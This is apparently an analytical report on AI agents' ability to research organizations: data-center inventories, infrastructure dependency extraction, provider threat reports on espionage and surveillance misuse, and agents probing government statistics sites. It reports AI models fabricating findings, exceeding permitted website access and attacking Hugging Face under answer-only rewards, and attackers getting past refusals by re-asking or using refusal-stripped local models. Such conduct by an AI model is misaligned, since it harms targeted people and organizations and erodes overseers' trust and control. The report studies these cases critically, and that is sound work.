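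Language models seem to have done little of this work. Xie and colleagues summarize a method that Xie and Suh published in *Energy and AI*, and the summary describes no role for language models in collecting or classifying facilities. They declare using language models only for help with code, editing, formatting and checking references. The inventory therefore shows what public evidence contains but doesn't test how much of it an agent can find.

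In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a larger share of the work. They looked for groups of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. A program sent Google a fixed set of queries for each 12-day period from 2019 to early 2025, and the searches returned more than 20,000 websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each one and listed any AI supercomputers it mentioned, with the number and type of chips. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The AI search service Perplexity gathered more sources on each, and people then checked them.

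The final dataset has 825 entries, 99 of which fall outside the definition. Some entries came from other lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, so at most a third of GPT-4o's candidates ended up in the dataset. This fraction doesn't measure precision, because many of the rejected candidates may be real systems that were too small to include.

Pilz and colleagues estimated how much their dataset missed by comparing it with analysts' estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers have made. The dataset accounts for about 1.2 million of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million chips, and they put its coverage at 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025. It includes 20 to 37 percent of NVIDIA's H100 chips but less than 4 percent of the chips that Google designs for itself. NVIDIA attracts customers by publicizing successful projects, while Google used its chips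 internally and had little reason to say where they were. As with supply links, outsiders can find more when someone benefits from publishing the information.

Open sources can also become unavailable. Website owners in China have removed pages that public reports cited, or replaced them with malware, so Pilz and colleagues kept their method for finding Chinese systems secret.

More recent work covers much more of the total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reported that Epoch AI's database listed just over 60 sites in July 2026, which accounted for about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September it listed 86 sites, which accounted for 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 percent for December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval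 is wide because the world total is an estimate.

A few sites can account for so much capacity because the largest are enormous. These are also hard to miss because they take months or years to build and usually need permits. Epoch AI expects to have missed many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of AI computing.

### How much of the work was automatic?

Epoch AI's staff do most of their research themselves. They use AI tools to search local permit databases and find company statements, which often turns up a precise address. People then inspect the documents and satellite images and decide on the estimates.

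| Project | Who or what found the candidates | Who or what read the evidence | Who or what made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Directories and public web pages | No language model described | Statistical model and fixed rules, with manual checks |
| Pilz and colleagues | Mainly fixed search queries and existing lists | GPT-4o, then people | People |
| Epoch AI's data center database | People, helped by AI tools | People, helped by AI tools | People |

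None of these projects had an agent find and describe facilities from start to finish. Epoch AI comes closest, but it doesn't measure how much its AI tools find or how often they are wrong. Researchers could use its database to test an agent by giving the agent a region and a date and counting how many of the known sites it reports, although they would need to check by hand any sites that aren't in the database.

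### What a facility is for

Operators rarely state whether a data center runs AI or ordinary services such as streaming and web hosting, so Xie and colleagues looked for evidence about particular sites, such as AI hardware or a building designed for it. They screened 2,280 records about 451 candidate observations and found enough evidence for 181 (40 percent). Even if each of the 181 is a separate facility, they make up less than 2 percent of the inventory.

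Xie and colleagues did not conclude that the other facilities do no AI work. They classed a site without evidence as unresolved.

To go further, they trained a statistical model called a gradient-boosted decision tree, which combines many small sets of yes-or-no questions. It learned how sites with direct evidence of AI differ from the rest in features such as power capacity, cooling and the density of the equipment. Xie and colleagues turned these patterns into rules and tested them on companies that the model had not seen:

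$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share with AI evidence among sites the rule selects}}{\text{share with AI evidence among all sites in the test}}$$

If 2 percent of all the test sites have evidence of AI and 10 percent of the selected sites do, the enrichment is 5. A selection rule with that score is useful for deciding where to look. But the other 90 percent of the selected sites could be undisclosed AI facilities or false alarms, and the score can't show which.

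The inventory counts 391 AI-oriented facilities by 2030, including sites that companies are still planning or building. At most 181 of them can have direct evidence for that label, so at least 210 got it because their infrastructure matched the rules. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of how AI affects power systems, instead uses a classification from the data company Aterio.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, relied far more on a language model, and their results are harder to check. They collected company reports, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025 to predict where six large technology companies would build next. The existing sites came from S&P Capital IQ. A fixed retrieval system found relevant passages, and GPT-4o-mini predicted likely regions partly from how positive the passages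 sounded. The score for region $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{S_i R_i}{\sum_j S_j R_j}$$

where $S_i$ is the tone of the text, from −1 to +1, and $R_i$ is its relevance to the query. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee one. With two equally relevant regions whose tones are 0.6 and −0.2, it gives probabilities of 1.5 and −0.5. Tone is also weak evidence of a construction plan, since companies tend to describe most of their markets cheerfully.

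GPT-4o-mini then supplied figures for each likely site, including how many AI chips it has and how busy they are. Companies seldom publish either figure. Xie and colleagues also estimate missing figures, but they use fixed formulas and values from comparable sites. In Chen's pipeline, the language model supplies a number with a note on the assumptions behind it. A reader who sees only the finished table could easily mistake these estimates for figures found in a source.

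Chen and colleagues report one cross-check. They project that the six companies will use between 239 and 295 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, and a forecast from the International Energy Agency implies about 265. This agreement provides almost no support for the individual sites. Chen and colleagues assume that consumption at existing facilities will grow by 10 percent a year from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024, which alone gives

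$$118 \times 1.10^6 \approx 209$$

At least 70 percent of the projected total therefore comes from an assumed growth rate. The model could have passed even if it had put every new site in the wrong region.

### What satellite images add

An agent that reads only text will tend to repeat what companies announce. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compared announcements about two data centers with satellite images and found inconsistencies in both cases. The images show when construction begins, how many buildings are on a site and what power and cooling equipment surrounds them, but not the chips inside. Smaller data centers may occupy ordinary city buildings, and even a large one can look like a warehouse.

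Analysts can still estimate a good deal about the interior. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and estimates how much power the computers draw. Unless it knows which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner had recently bought. The number of chips is then

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{power for computing}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{overhead}}$$

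where the overhead covers the other parts of the servers and the network. Suppose that a site draws 100 megawatts for computing, each chip uses 1 kilowatt and the overhead is 1.74, a value Epoch AI uses for some servers. The site would have about 57,000 chips.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In this example, that means a range of 41,000 to 80,000 chips, even if the chip type is right. Where other evidence was available, the cooling estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted its model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. In one case, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

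Combining several sources gives a better estimate than using any one of them. For one campus, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But even when the power figure is accurate, it is often unclear who uses the computers, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers under secret agreements.

People interpreted the images in this work, and Epoch AI gives no accuracy figures for AI models on the same task. The results therefore show what information the images contain, but not whether an agent could identify a facility from them. A test of that ability would need to include many similar-looking warehouses and factories, because a model that labeled every large building a data center would have perfect recall.

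### How a facility works inside

Even governments have trouble getting data about the inside of data centers. In a pilot study, the US Energy Information Administration sought energy use data from 50 data centers and got 9 responses, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025). ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which advocates more disclosure, says electricity data for individual facilities is still lacking.

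To understand how a facility works, an outsider needs to know which parts depend on which others, which is more complex than knowing its total electricity use. In *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling*, Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can extract such dependencies from technical documents. They used one document for each of nine projects in natural gas, water and electricity distribution. Three of the documents describe invented systems.

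The researchers gave the documents to an extraction pipeline, so this tested how well it could read them. Three small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3-12B and Mistral-7B, worked separately on the same passages. Each first listed components, such as equipment, software and staff roles, and then proposed links between them. The models had to cite a supporting passage for every component and link.

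Each link has a direction. In Tolvane's workshop, for example, the saws might depend on the dust extraction because the firm doesn't allow sawing without it. Reversing the link would wrongly suggest that the extraction fails when a saw breaks. A link counted as fully correct only if both components, the direction and the relationship were right.

Later steps compared each proposal with its cited passage, merged different names for the same component, and checked that the relationship type was allowed. These steps removed most of the links.

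| Stage | Links remaining |
|---|---|
| The three models propose links | 3,215 |
| The cited passage supports the link | 1,504 |
| Both ends match components on the merged list | 403 |
| The relationship is of an allowed type, and duplicates are merged | 221 |
| The link fully matches one on the human list | 1 |

To make the human list, the researchers read all nine documents and recorded 284 components and 102 links. The pipeline found 197 of the components, a recall of 69 percent, but it reported 2,692 distinct names, so its precision was 7 percent. It fully recovered one of the links.

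The precision figure understates how well the models did. The researchers recorded only clear cases, while the models often listed individual pieces of control equipment that the human list left out. Scoring also required an exact match with a listed name, so a plural could count as an error. But accepting the 91 unmatched names that differed from a listed one only in such details would raise precision to just 11 percent.

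Missed components explain only part of the pipeline's difficulty with links. If it had an independent 0.69 chance of finding each component, it would have found both ends of about 49 of the 102 links ($0.69^2 \times 102$). It connected the right components in the right direction for only four links, and got the relationship wrong in three of those. Matching names was a major obstacle. Of the 1,502 supported links that reached the matching step, the program automatically matched both ends of only 27 percent, because it left unclear names unmatched.

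The models also rarely agreed with one another. Of the entries on the merged list of components, 21.5 percent came from at least two models, but only six of the 221 final links (2.7 percent) did. Only one link came from all three. Some of this disagreement is probably artificial, because the program may fail to match two models' descriptions of the same link if the wording differs.

### Why each link needs evidence

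Nurjahan and colleagues require evidence for each link because a single false one can change the apparent path by which a failure spreads. An engineer using the map might then protect the wrong equipment. The cited passages contradicted or failed to support 15 percent of the links the models proposed and were ambiguous for another 38 percent, but they supported 99.9 percent of the proposed components. A document that mentions a pump and a controller is good evidence that both exist, but it may not show that one depends on the other.

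Agreement between models is a poor substitute for this check. Three models that read the same sentence are still relying on one piece of evidence, and they can all make the same mistake. Requiring at least two models to find a link would also have removed 215 of the 221 links. Nurjahan and colleagues instead keep links that only one model found, record the supporting passage and leave the final decision to a person.

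They haven't yet shown how well this works. They did not compare the pipeline with a simpler one that has no evidence check, and they have not measured how much human review improves the map or how long the review takes. They also don't know how many of the 217 unmatched links are true, because the human list is deliberately cautious. The links in the automatic map are therefore suggestions for someone who can check them.

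An outsider would also need to obtain the documents. Nurjahan and colleagues chose models that run on an operator's own computers partly because infrastructure documents can contain sensitive details. An agent on the open web would often have less material to work with than these models did.

All three models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026, which would surely recover more of the links. A stronger model also contains more information about how water works and gas networks usually operate, so it could fill gaps in a document with plausible guesses. Many of these guesses would be right, which would make the wrong ones harder to notice unless the model had to cite a passage for each link.

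## What have attackers used agents to learn about organizations?

Some spies and criminals use AI systems to learn how organizations work. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run those systems. Google and Anthropic look for accounts that belong to hackers, intelligence services and fraudsters, close them, and publish some of what the users were doing.

These threat reports use "reconnaissance" for both public-source research and technical scanning. Public-source research means looking things up in places such as an organization's website and job adverts, for example to learn who runs a department or which firms supply it. In technical scanning, a program contacts the organization's computers to find out what software they run and where it has flaws. An agent can scan hundreds of organizations without learning who runs any of them, so autonomous reconnaissance is often no evidence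 of how well agents do research.

### Job roles, salaries and separatists

The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how government-backed groups used Gemini models in late 2025. A North Korean group that Google calls UNC2970 searched for information on major cybersecurity and defense companies, and mapped specific technical jobs and their salaries. The group's members pose as corporate recruiters, and a fake job offer is more convincing with the right title and pay. Google disabled the group's accounts but doesn't report that any offer based on this research fooled anyone.

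A China-based group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on the structure and operations of separatist organizations in several countries. Google saw no attack that came directly from this research, although the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. Most tests have agents research listed companies and cabinet ministers, but separatist movements have good reasons to hide who leads them, so it is hard to guess how good the group's profiles of them were.

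Google's clearest example of research followed by an attack is UNC6418, a group it hasn't attributed to any country. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. An Iranian group, APT42, looked up official email addresses and researched potential business partners to find a plausible reason to write. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. Google doesn't report how many people replied, and experiments on volunteers are better evidence of whether such messages work.

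None of this required an agent, and the groups may have just asked a chatbot a series of questions. Google wrote in February that attackers were only beginning to show interest in agents, and that it had seen no breakthrough capabilities.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more ambitious requests. Attackers asked models for the detailed hierarchy of particular departments at large enterprises, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for the enterprises' relationships with other firms. One attacker asked for the exact make and model of a particular person's computer and for photographs of the person using it.

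An accurate answer to the first request would combine an organization chart with a relationship map. Google doesn't say how accurate the answers were, and there is reason to doubt them, because most private firms publish neither a staff roster nor a list of their suppliers. A model could still produce a chart that looks complete. But a phishing attacker can tolerate many errors, because emailing the wrong person does the attacker almost no harm unless that person reports it.

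The agents Google described in May did technical scanning. A group with suspected links to China aimed two agent systems at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One system stored its findings in a memory and used them to choose which scanning tool to run next. It made many decisions on its own, but it collected information about computers, not about the firm's staff or suppliers.

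Google's later updates put more emphasis on autonomy. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that by September criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Google's November update, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), describes a shift to autonomous attacks.

### An espionage campaign that was mostly scanning

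Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People picked the organizations and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

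Anthropic based that estimate on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, so it describes Claude's share of the labor, not how much Claude could find out about an organization from outside. The reconnaissance was technical scanning, and most of what Claude learned about the organizations beyond their computer systems came from data it helped steal. Claude sorted that data by intelligence value, largely without human help.

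Anthropic says Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. Some of the login details it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. Anthropic gives no error rate, but says the group had to check all the results carefully.

Two examples in the same account suggest that people had little time to check Claude's findings. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest times do too, people contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the working time. Either they did most of their checking later, or they acted on many findings that nobody had verified.

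The security software company Splunk does not consider the campaign a turning point. It argues in *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies* that the group used the model like "a junior operator" in an automated system the group already had.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of what attackers use AI for than single cases do. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each user did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. Sixty-nine percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

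Guru and colleagues don't give the share of accounts that used Claude for reconnaissance. The fourth most common technique appeared in 54.9 percent of accounts, so no single reconnaissance technique can have appeared in more than that, but the share that used at least one could be higher. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of research, because MITRE's reconnaissance category covers both scanning a network and reading a company's website.

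Attackers misused Claude Code from four in five of the accounts, so most of them had an agent available. They may not have let the agent choose its own steps, since people can use a coding agent to write one script at a time.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score, the sum of ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic rated the model's contribution, and the study included no comparison with attackers who had no AI.

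Verizon used some of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches. The attackers in the report used AI to choose victims as well as to write malware, according to TechTarget. Verizon concluded that AI mainly automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, but added that rapid progress could make this conclusion out of date (Devdiscourse, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*).

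### Dossiers, suppliers and a fleet of collectors

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives much more detail on public-source research. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Seven of them collected information on organizations or people connected with them, mainly from public sources.

| Who (Anthropic's label) | What they researched | What the AI system did | Known result |
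|---|---|---|---|
| China-based defense writer with a team of three (GTG-17003) | A microwave weapon, its suppliers and their owners | Research and drafting over dozens of sessions | Briefings meant for senior leaders |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students (GTG-10007) | US military and government websites, social media | Collected, summarized and scored material on a schedule | Digests on an internal website |
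| Iran-linked user (GTG-30004) | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Filled in profiles for an existing list of targets | Profiles, use unknown |
| Iran-linked user (GTG-30005) | US naval forces in the region | Compiled handbooks with a program that Claude helped to write | Targeting recommendations, use unknown |
| China-based religious affairs unit (GTG-14020) | Churches, Tibetan Buddhist bodies, Falun Gong and their leaders | Filled in dossier templates for one operator | Thousands of investigations a month |
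| Chinese local state security bureau (GTG-14021) | Activists and human rights organizations abroad | Wrote daily briefings | Briefings and a manual for colleagues |
| User linked to UAE officials (GTG-84002) | 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists, UN investigators | Wrote personal files under standing instructions | No confirmation that the files reached anyone |

The microwave weapon case most resembles the supply chain research in academic studies. The weapon had become public only days earlier, and the user wanted to know which device generates its microwaves and who makes that device. The user worked with Claude to rank the possible answers by probability, revise them as evidence came in, and trace who owned the suspected suppliers. They used more than a dozen open and commercial databases and graded sources by credibility. The user also drafted disclosure requests to a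 foreign military office, so some of the answers were evidently not yet public. Anthropic calls this state-grade tradecraft but doesn't say whether the user identified the right supplier. A good method is only indirect evidence of a correct answer, especially when someone has deliberately obscured the supply chain.

The Chinese-speaking group's collection system was the most autonomous of the seven. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule without human involvement and downloaded material such as contract notices from public US websites. Another program summarized and scored it. Scheduled collection is a good way to notice changes, an ability most benchmarks don't test. But the system is close to an extraction pipeline, because it visits chosen websites on a timetable and passes the text to a model for scoring. Anthropic calls the collectors agents but doesn't explain how much they decided for themselves.

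AI mainly let the religious affairs unit produce more investigations. The unit once had many teams of analysts, and Anthropic says a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. If the number were 2,000, one person working 160 hours a month would have less than five minutes to check each investigation, so many errors would probably get through. The unit also collected floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings, but Anthropic doesn't say where these came from or whether they were accurate.

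At the price per politician in Zhu and colleagues' study, the UAE-linked user could have compiled career histories for all 18 members of parliament for less than $4, though the files went beyond careers. A dossier may also look impressive but contain very little knowledge. In another operation in the same report, a Turkish company's platform produced dossiers on a Malaysian opposition politician and civil society groups. Anthropic says the allegations in them were invented, and Claude's own research found nothing to support claims against named people.

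A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look for suppliers and intermediaries for goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defense customers. Claude worked with browser agents that collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender. It also drafted a change of recipient for an order that the manager described as already shipped. If that is true, at least one deal went ahead, though Anthropic doesn't say that Claude had found the supplier.

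In Anthropic's cases, people still chose most of the targets and reviewed the results. There were exceptions, such as an Iranian unit that had Claude analyze more than 155,000 social media posts and used the analysis to pick 39 opposition accounts to watch. But Anthropic describes no case in which an agent started with only a broad aim, decided which organizations mattered and researched them from public sources.

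These results also come from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are below Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic found use of the stronger Fable or Mythos models in only one case, which concerned copying a model's abilities. The same users would probably get more accurate research from the best models of late 2026 if they had access and the models didn't refuse.

### Stolen files and paid informants

Some of the most useful information described in the September report was never public. A Russian espionage group, whose activity matches public reports on the state-linked hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to compile lists of phishing targets from public information, and later obtained mail from at least eight organizations. This is the strongest example of public research that led to successful action, but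 the group also used AI for scanning, running the attacks and much else, so it is impossible to tell how much the public research contributed.

The group also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and analyzed it for several days. According to Anthropic, the analysis revealed the system's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as an unannounced product. None of the supply chain studies that used public sources tried to find a particular product's parts list.

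A China-based user wanted information about Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and had material from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned it into profiles of people who might have access to the units. The user, who knew no Arabic, then had Claude write and translate messages offering some of them money for reports, presumably because the chats did not contain the information the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone accepted.

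In both cases, AI helped the attackers get information they could not have found with a search engine. Attackers who are willing to steal or bribe are therefore less constrained by the limits of open sources than the benchmarks suggest. But theft and bribery can fail or be discovered, and Anthropic detected both operations.

### Twelve agents and eleven countries

Security firms have also documented attacks. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, from November 2026, describes one person in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Some agents built and maintained the system, while others scanned for flaws and attacked. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical and personal data.

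The attacks succeeded in far fewer places than they targeted. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the attacker collected data from organizations in three countries.

Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them, and some requested proof that the work was legal. The operator switched to locally run models whose refusals had been removed. According to Acronis, these models were less effective, made many mistakes and produced more output than one person could handle. They also had instructions not to bother the operator. They once skipped a Honduran military base, classifying it as out of scope, although the operator might well have wanted it.

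The agents could therefore act on hundreds of organizations without reliably judging which ones mattered to their operator. Judging this takes some understanding of what an organization does and what its data is worth, which scanning alone doesn't provide.

In a more efficient attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The Israeli security firm Dream disclosed the attack. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed it but described a combination of conventional hacking and AI agents, including OpenClaw, so "fully autonomous" in the headline is probably too strong. The mapping was again technical. The attackers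 learned about the organizations' people from the personnel records, which cover the ordinary staff whom agents have most trouble finding in open sources.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Outsiders discovered these last two cases because an attack leaves traces on the victim's computers. Reading an organization's website looks like any other visit, and reading about the organization elsewhere leaves no trace with it. Public-source research is therefore visible mainly to the AI provider, so the lack of reports from security firms doesn't mean such research is rare.

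Each provider sees only the activity on its own platform. Google could see how Temp.HEX used Gemini but not how the group used other AI tools. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform writes its dossiers with local models and is still running. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, expect more attackers to move to models they run themselves, which no provider can monitor. They work for Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting attackers inside networks and would benefit if customers believed this, but the BOSSAI operator did make that move.

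The published cases were also selected, so they can't show how common research on organizations is. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail. Both sets also leave out attackers who concealed their purpose well.

Providers rarely measure how much the model added to an operation. Anthropic says it looks at the effects on speed, scale and depth, but it mostly compares the model with the staff an operation would supposedly have needed without it. A proper test would give the same assignment to analysts with and without the model, then check their facts. The San Diego study of consenting volunteers came close to this, and found its system faster but less accurate than the human analyst. The threat reports' claims about speed and scale are quite believable, since a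 provider can count documents and sessions. Their claims about depth are weaker, because neither Google nor Anthropic has published an accuracy check of the profiles.

Commercial interests affect the reports too. Google's November announcement of autonomous attacks also advertises its AI defense product, and Acronis and Tenable sell security services. Anthropic may want to look vigilant without making its product seem too useful to criminals. The Taiwanese ministry's confirmation is valuable because the ministry has no such product to sell. News coverage often adds less evidence than it seems to. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for instance, relies on Anthropic's account of its cases, so it isn't a second source for them.

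The providers probably miss much of the research done even on their own platforms, because it looks like ordinary work. Anthropic says that each of the Russian procurement manager's requests seemed mundane, and Google says much the same of the North Korean group's searches for jobs and salaries. Safeguards did not reliably stop such work either. Claude refused to write one Chinese report on people the state considered troublesome, but produced usable guidance when the user asked again. In the same case, the state security bureau got its briefings on activists and human rights groups over many sessions without a refusal. A developer who relies on monitoring would therefore have to judge a user's purpose from a long series of requests, almost any of which a journalist or market researcher could have made.

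## What happens when agents do ordinary research on institutions unattended?

Banks, sales teams, journalists and government analysts make many of the same requests as the users whose accounts Google and Anthropic closed. A bank researches a company before lending to it, a salesperson looks for likely customers, and a reporter tries to find out who owns a contractor. A person usually reads the answers before anyone acts on them. But in 2026, agents also did this kind of research apparently with nobody watching each step, and some left traces that show how an agent learns about an institution as it works.

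### Lawful research and its results

A deployment is useful evidence only if it has a named user and a result that others can check. Epoch AI's data center database, which its staff compile with the help of AI tools, comes close to meeting this standard.

Intelligence agencies say less about their results. According to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026), all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a generative AI platform built by the CIA. Osiris processes large amounts of open-source material and writes summaries to support decisions. This description, from a white paper by Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, doesn't cover how often the summaries are right. Summarizing supplied documents is also closer to the reading step of an extraction pipeline than to the work of an agent.

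Collins reports that Operation Sable Spear, a 2019 US investigation of illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking, used AI to go through unclassified data and identify companies and people involved in illegal activity. Brian Drake, then director of AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the work would have been impossible without AI. But the operation took place years before language-model agents existed, so it doesn't show how well such agents do this kind of research, only that agencies value it.

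Private users probably have little reason to publish their agents' error rates. A bank that discovers its agent missed a fifth of a borrower's subsidiaries gains nothing by announcing it, and a vendor will prefer to advertise the hours its customers saved. The best-documented unattended research of 2026 became public because it went wrong.

### A question about school counselors

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began to review what else its agents had done on the internet, and outside researchers also looked for traces of the agents' activity. Many of these traces led to websites that publish statistics.

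The clearest case comes from *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which the AI research lab Transluce published on September 30. Cable, Chiu and colleagues searched the public records of two web services, including the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. They found that on June 17, agents had made more than 200,000 requests, an average of more than two per second over the day, to a US Department of Education website that holds civil rights statistics on schools.

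The data the agents were looking for matches a question in DeepSearchQA, the benchmark on which agents have improved quickly. The question names the website and asks which of four states (South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia) had the most school counselors in 2017–2018 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Cable and colleagues infer that nobody had told the agents to hack anything, and that somebody was grading them on whether they could find obscure facts.

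The answer depends on only eight figures, the number of counselors and the number of victims in each state, so 200,000 requests is about 25,000 per figure. A single agent probably didn't send them all, because developers often have a model attempt the same question many times during training. If each attempt took 100 requests, the total would represent 2,000 attempts. We therefore can't judge any one agent's efficiency from the total, but a small question can put a large load on a public website when a developer runs many agents at once.

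The match also matters for the benchmark because, if the agents were being trained and not just tested, later OpenAI models may have memorized some of the DeepSearchQA answers.

### How the agents learned the site's codes

The question is in plain English, but the website identifies its data by number. The 2017–2018 school year is number 9, victims of race-based bullying are number 130, and the four states are numbers 11, 28, 41 and 46. An agent had to work out these numbers before it could request the right data. Cable and colleagues found that agents often found them by querying the site repeatedly, in many cases by trying the numbers in order.

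The state codes are the positions of GA, NC, SC and VA in an alphabetical list of postal abbreviations that includes the District of Columbia. An agent that noticed this pattern could have predicted the other states' codes, although nothing in the published traces shows that any agent did. Knowing the standard numbering used in many federal datasets could have misled an agent, because Georgia is number 13 in that numbering, while number 13 on this site is Iowa if the pattern holds.

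The agents seem to have learned the codes during the task. These codes are a small piece of institutional knowledge, because they reflect how an agency divides and labels its data, which its staff know but outsiders usually don't. Leaving them out of a model's training would have delayed these agents only by the time it took to try some numbers. The agents could also act on this knowledge in a narrow sense, because an agent with the right codes can retrieve the figures.

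But the case was easy. The question named the website to use, so the agents didn't have to find out which agency collects the data. The codes describe one database and don't show who runs the office or how it makes decisions. The database also answered automatically, so the agents could guess wrong with almost no consequence. A person such as Tolvane's purchasing manager would not answer 200,000 questions about timber, or even 20, so trial and error works on institutions only where a machine answers.

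Agents may also retain what they learn this way after the task. An agent normally loses its findings when a run ends, unless it saves notes. But training strengthens whatever behavior led to a correct answer, so a model could retain some of the codes and, more importantly, the habit of probing an unfamiliar system until it understands how the system works. Developers who removed institutional knowledge from a model's training texts might then put some of it back by training the model on live websites.

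Some agents also went beyond the access the websites permitted. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The same explanation would fit the agents' behavior on the statistics websites. If a grader rewards only the right answer, an agent has no incentive to stop when a website makes that answer hard to get.

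### The other websites

Cable and colleagues also found traces of agents on websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and agencies in five states. In Canada, 899 requests to the national archives concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

A separate investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, covered March to September 20 and counted 55 websites. They included the FBI's crime data explorer, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Asymmetric thinks the agents were assigned to research public health data, though it also found searches for trade figures.

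| Where the agents looked | What they sought | Basis for linking them to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Two SEC websites and US Census Bureau data | Public information | OpenAI's own disclosure |
| US Department of Education | School statistics | Labels in some requests, and the agents' methods |
| Canada's national archives | Divorce records, 1905 to 1911 | Similar methods only; the researchers don't confidently attribute it |
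| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Health and prescription statistics | Asymmetric's analysis |
| UN Trade and Development | Trade figures | Asymmetric's analysis |

These are all plausible sources for a factual question, and most are the official publishers of the data. Unlike the early agents that preferred content farms, these agents went to the right institutions, although the benchmark question, and perhaps other questions, specified where to look.

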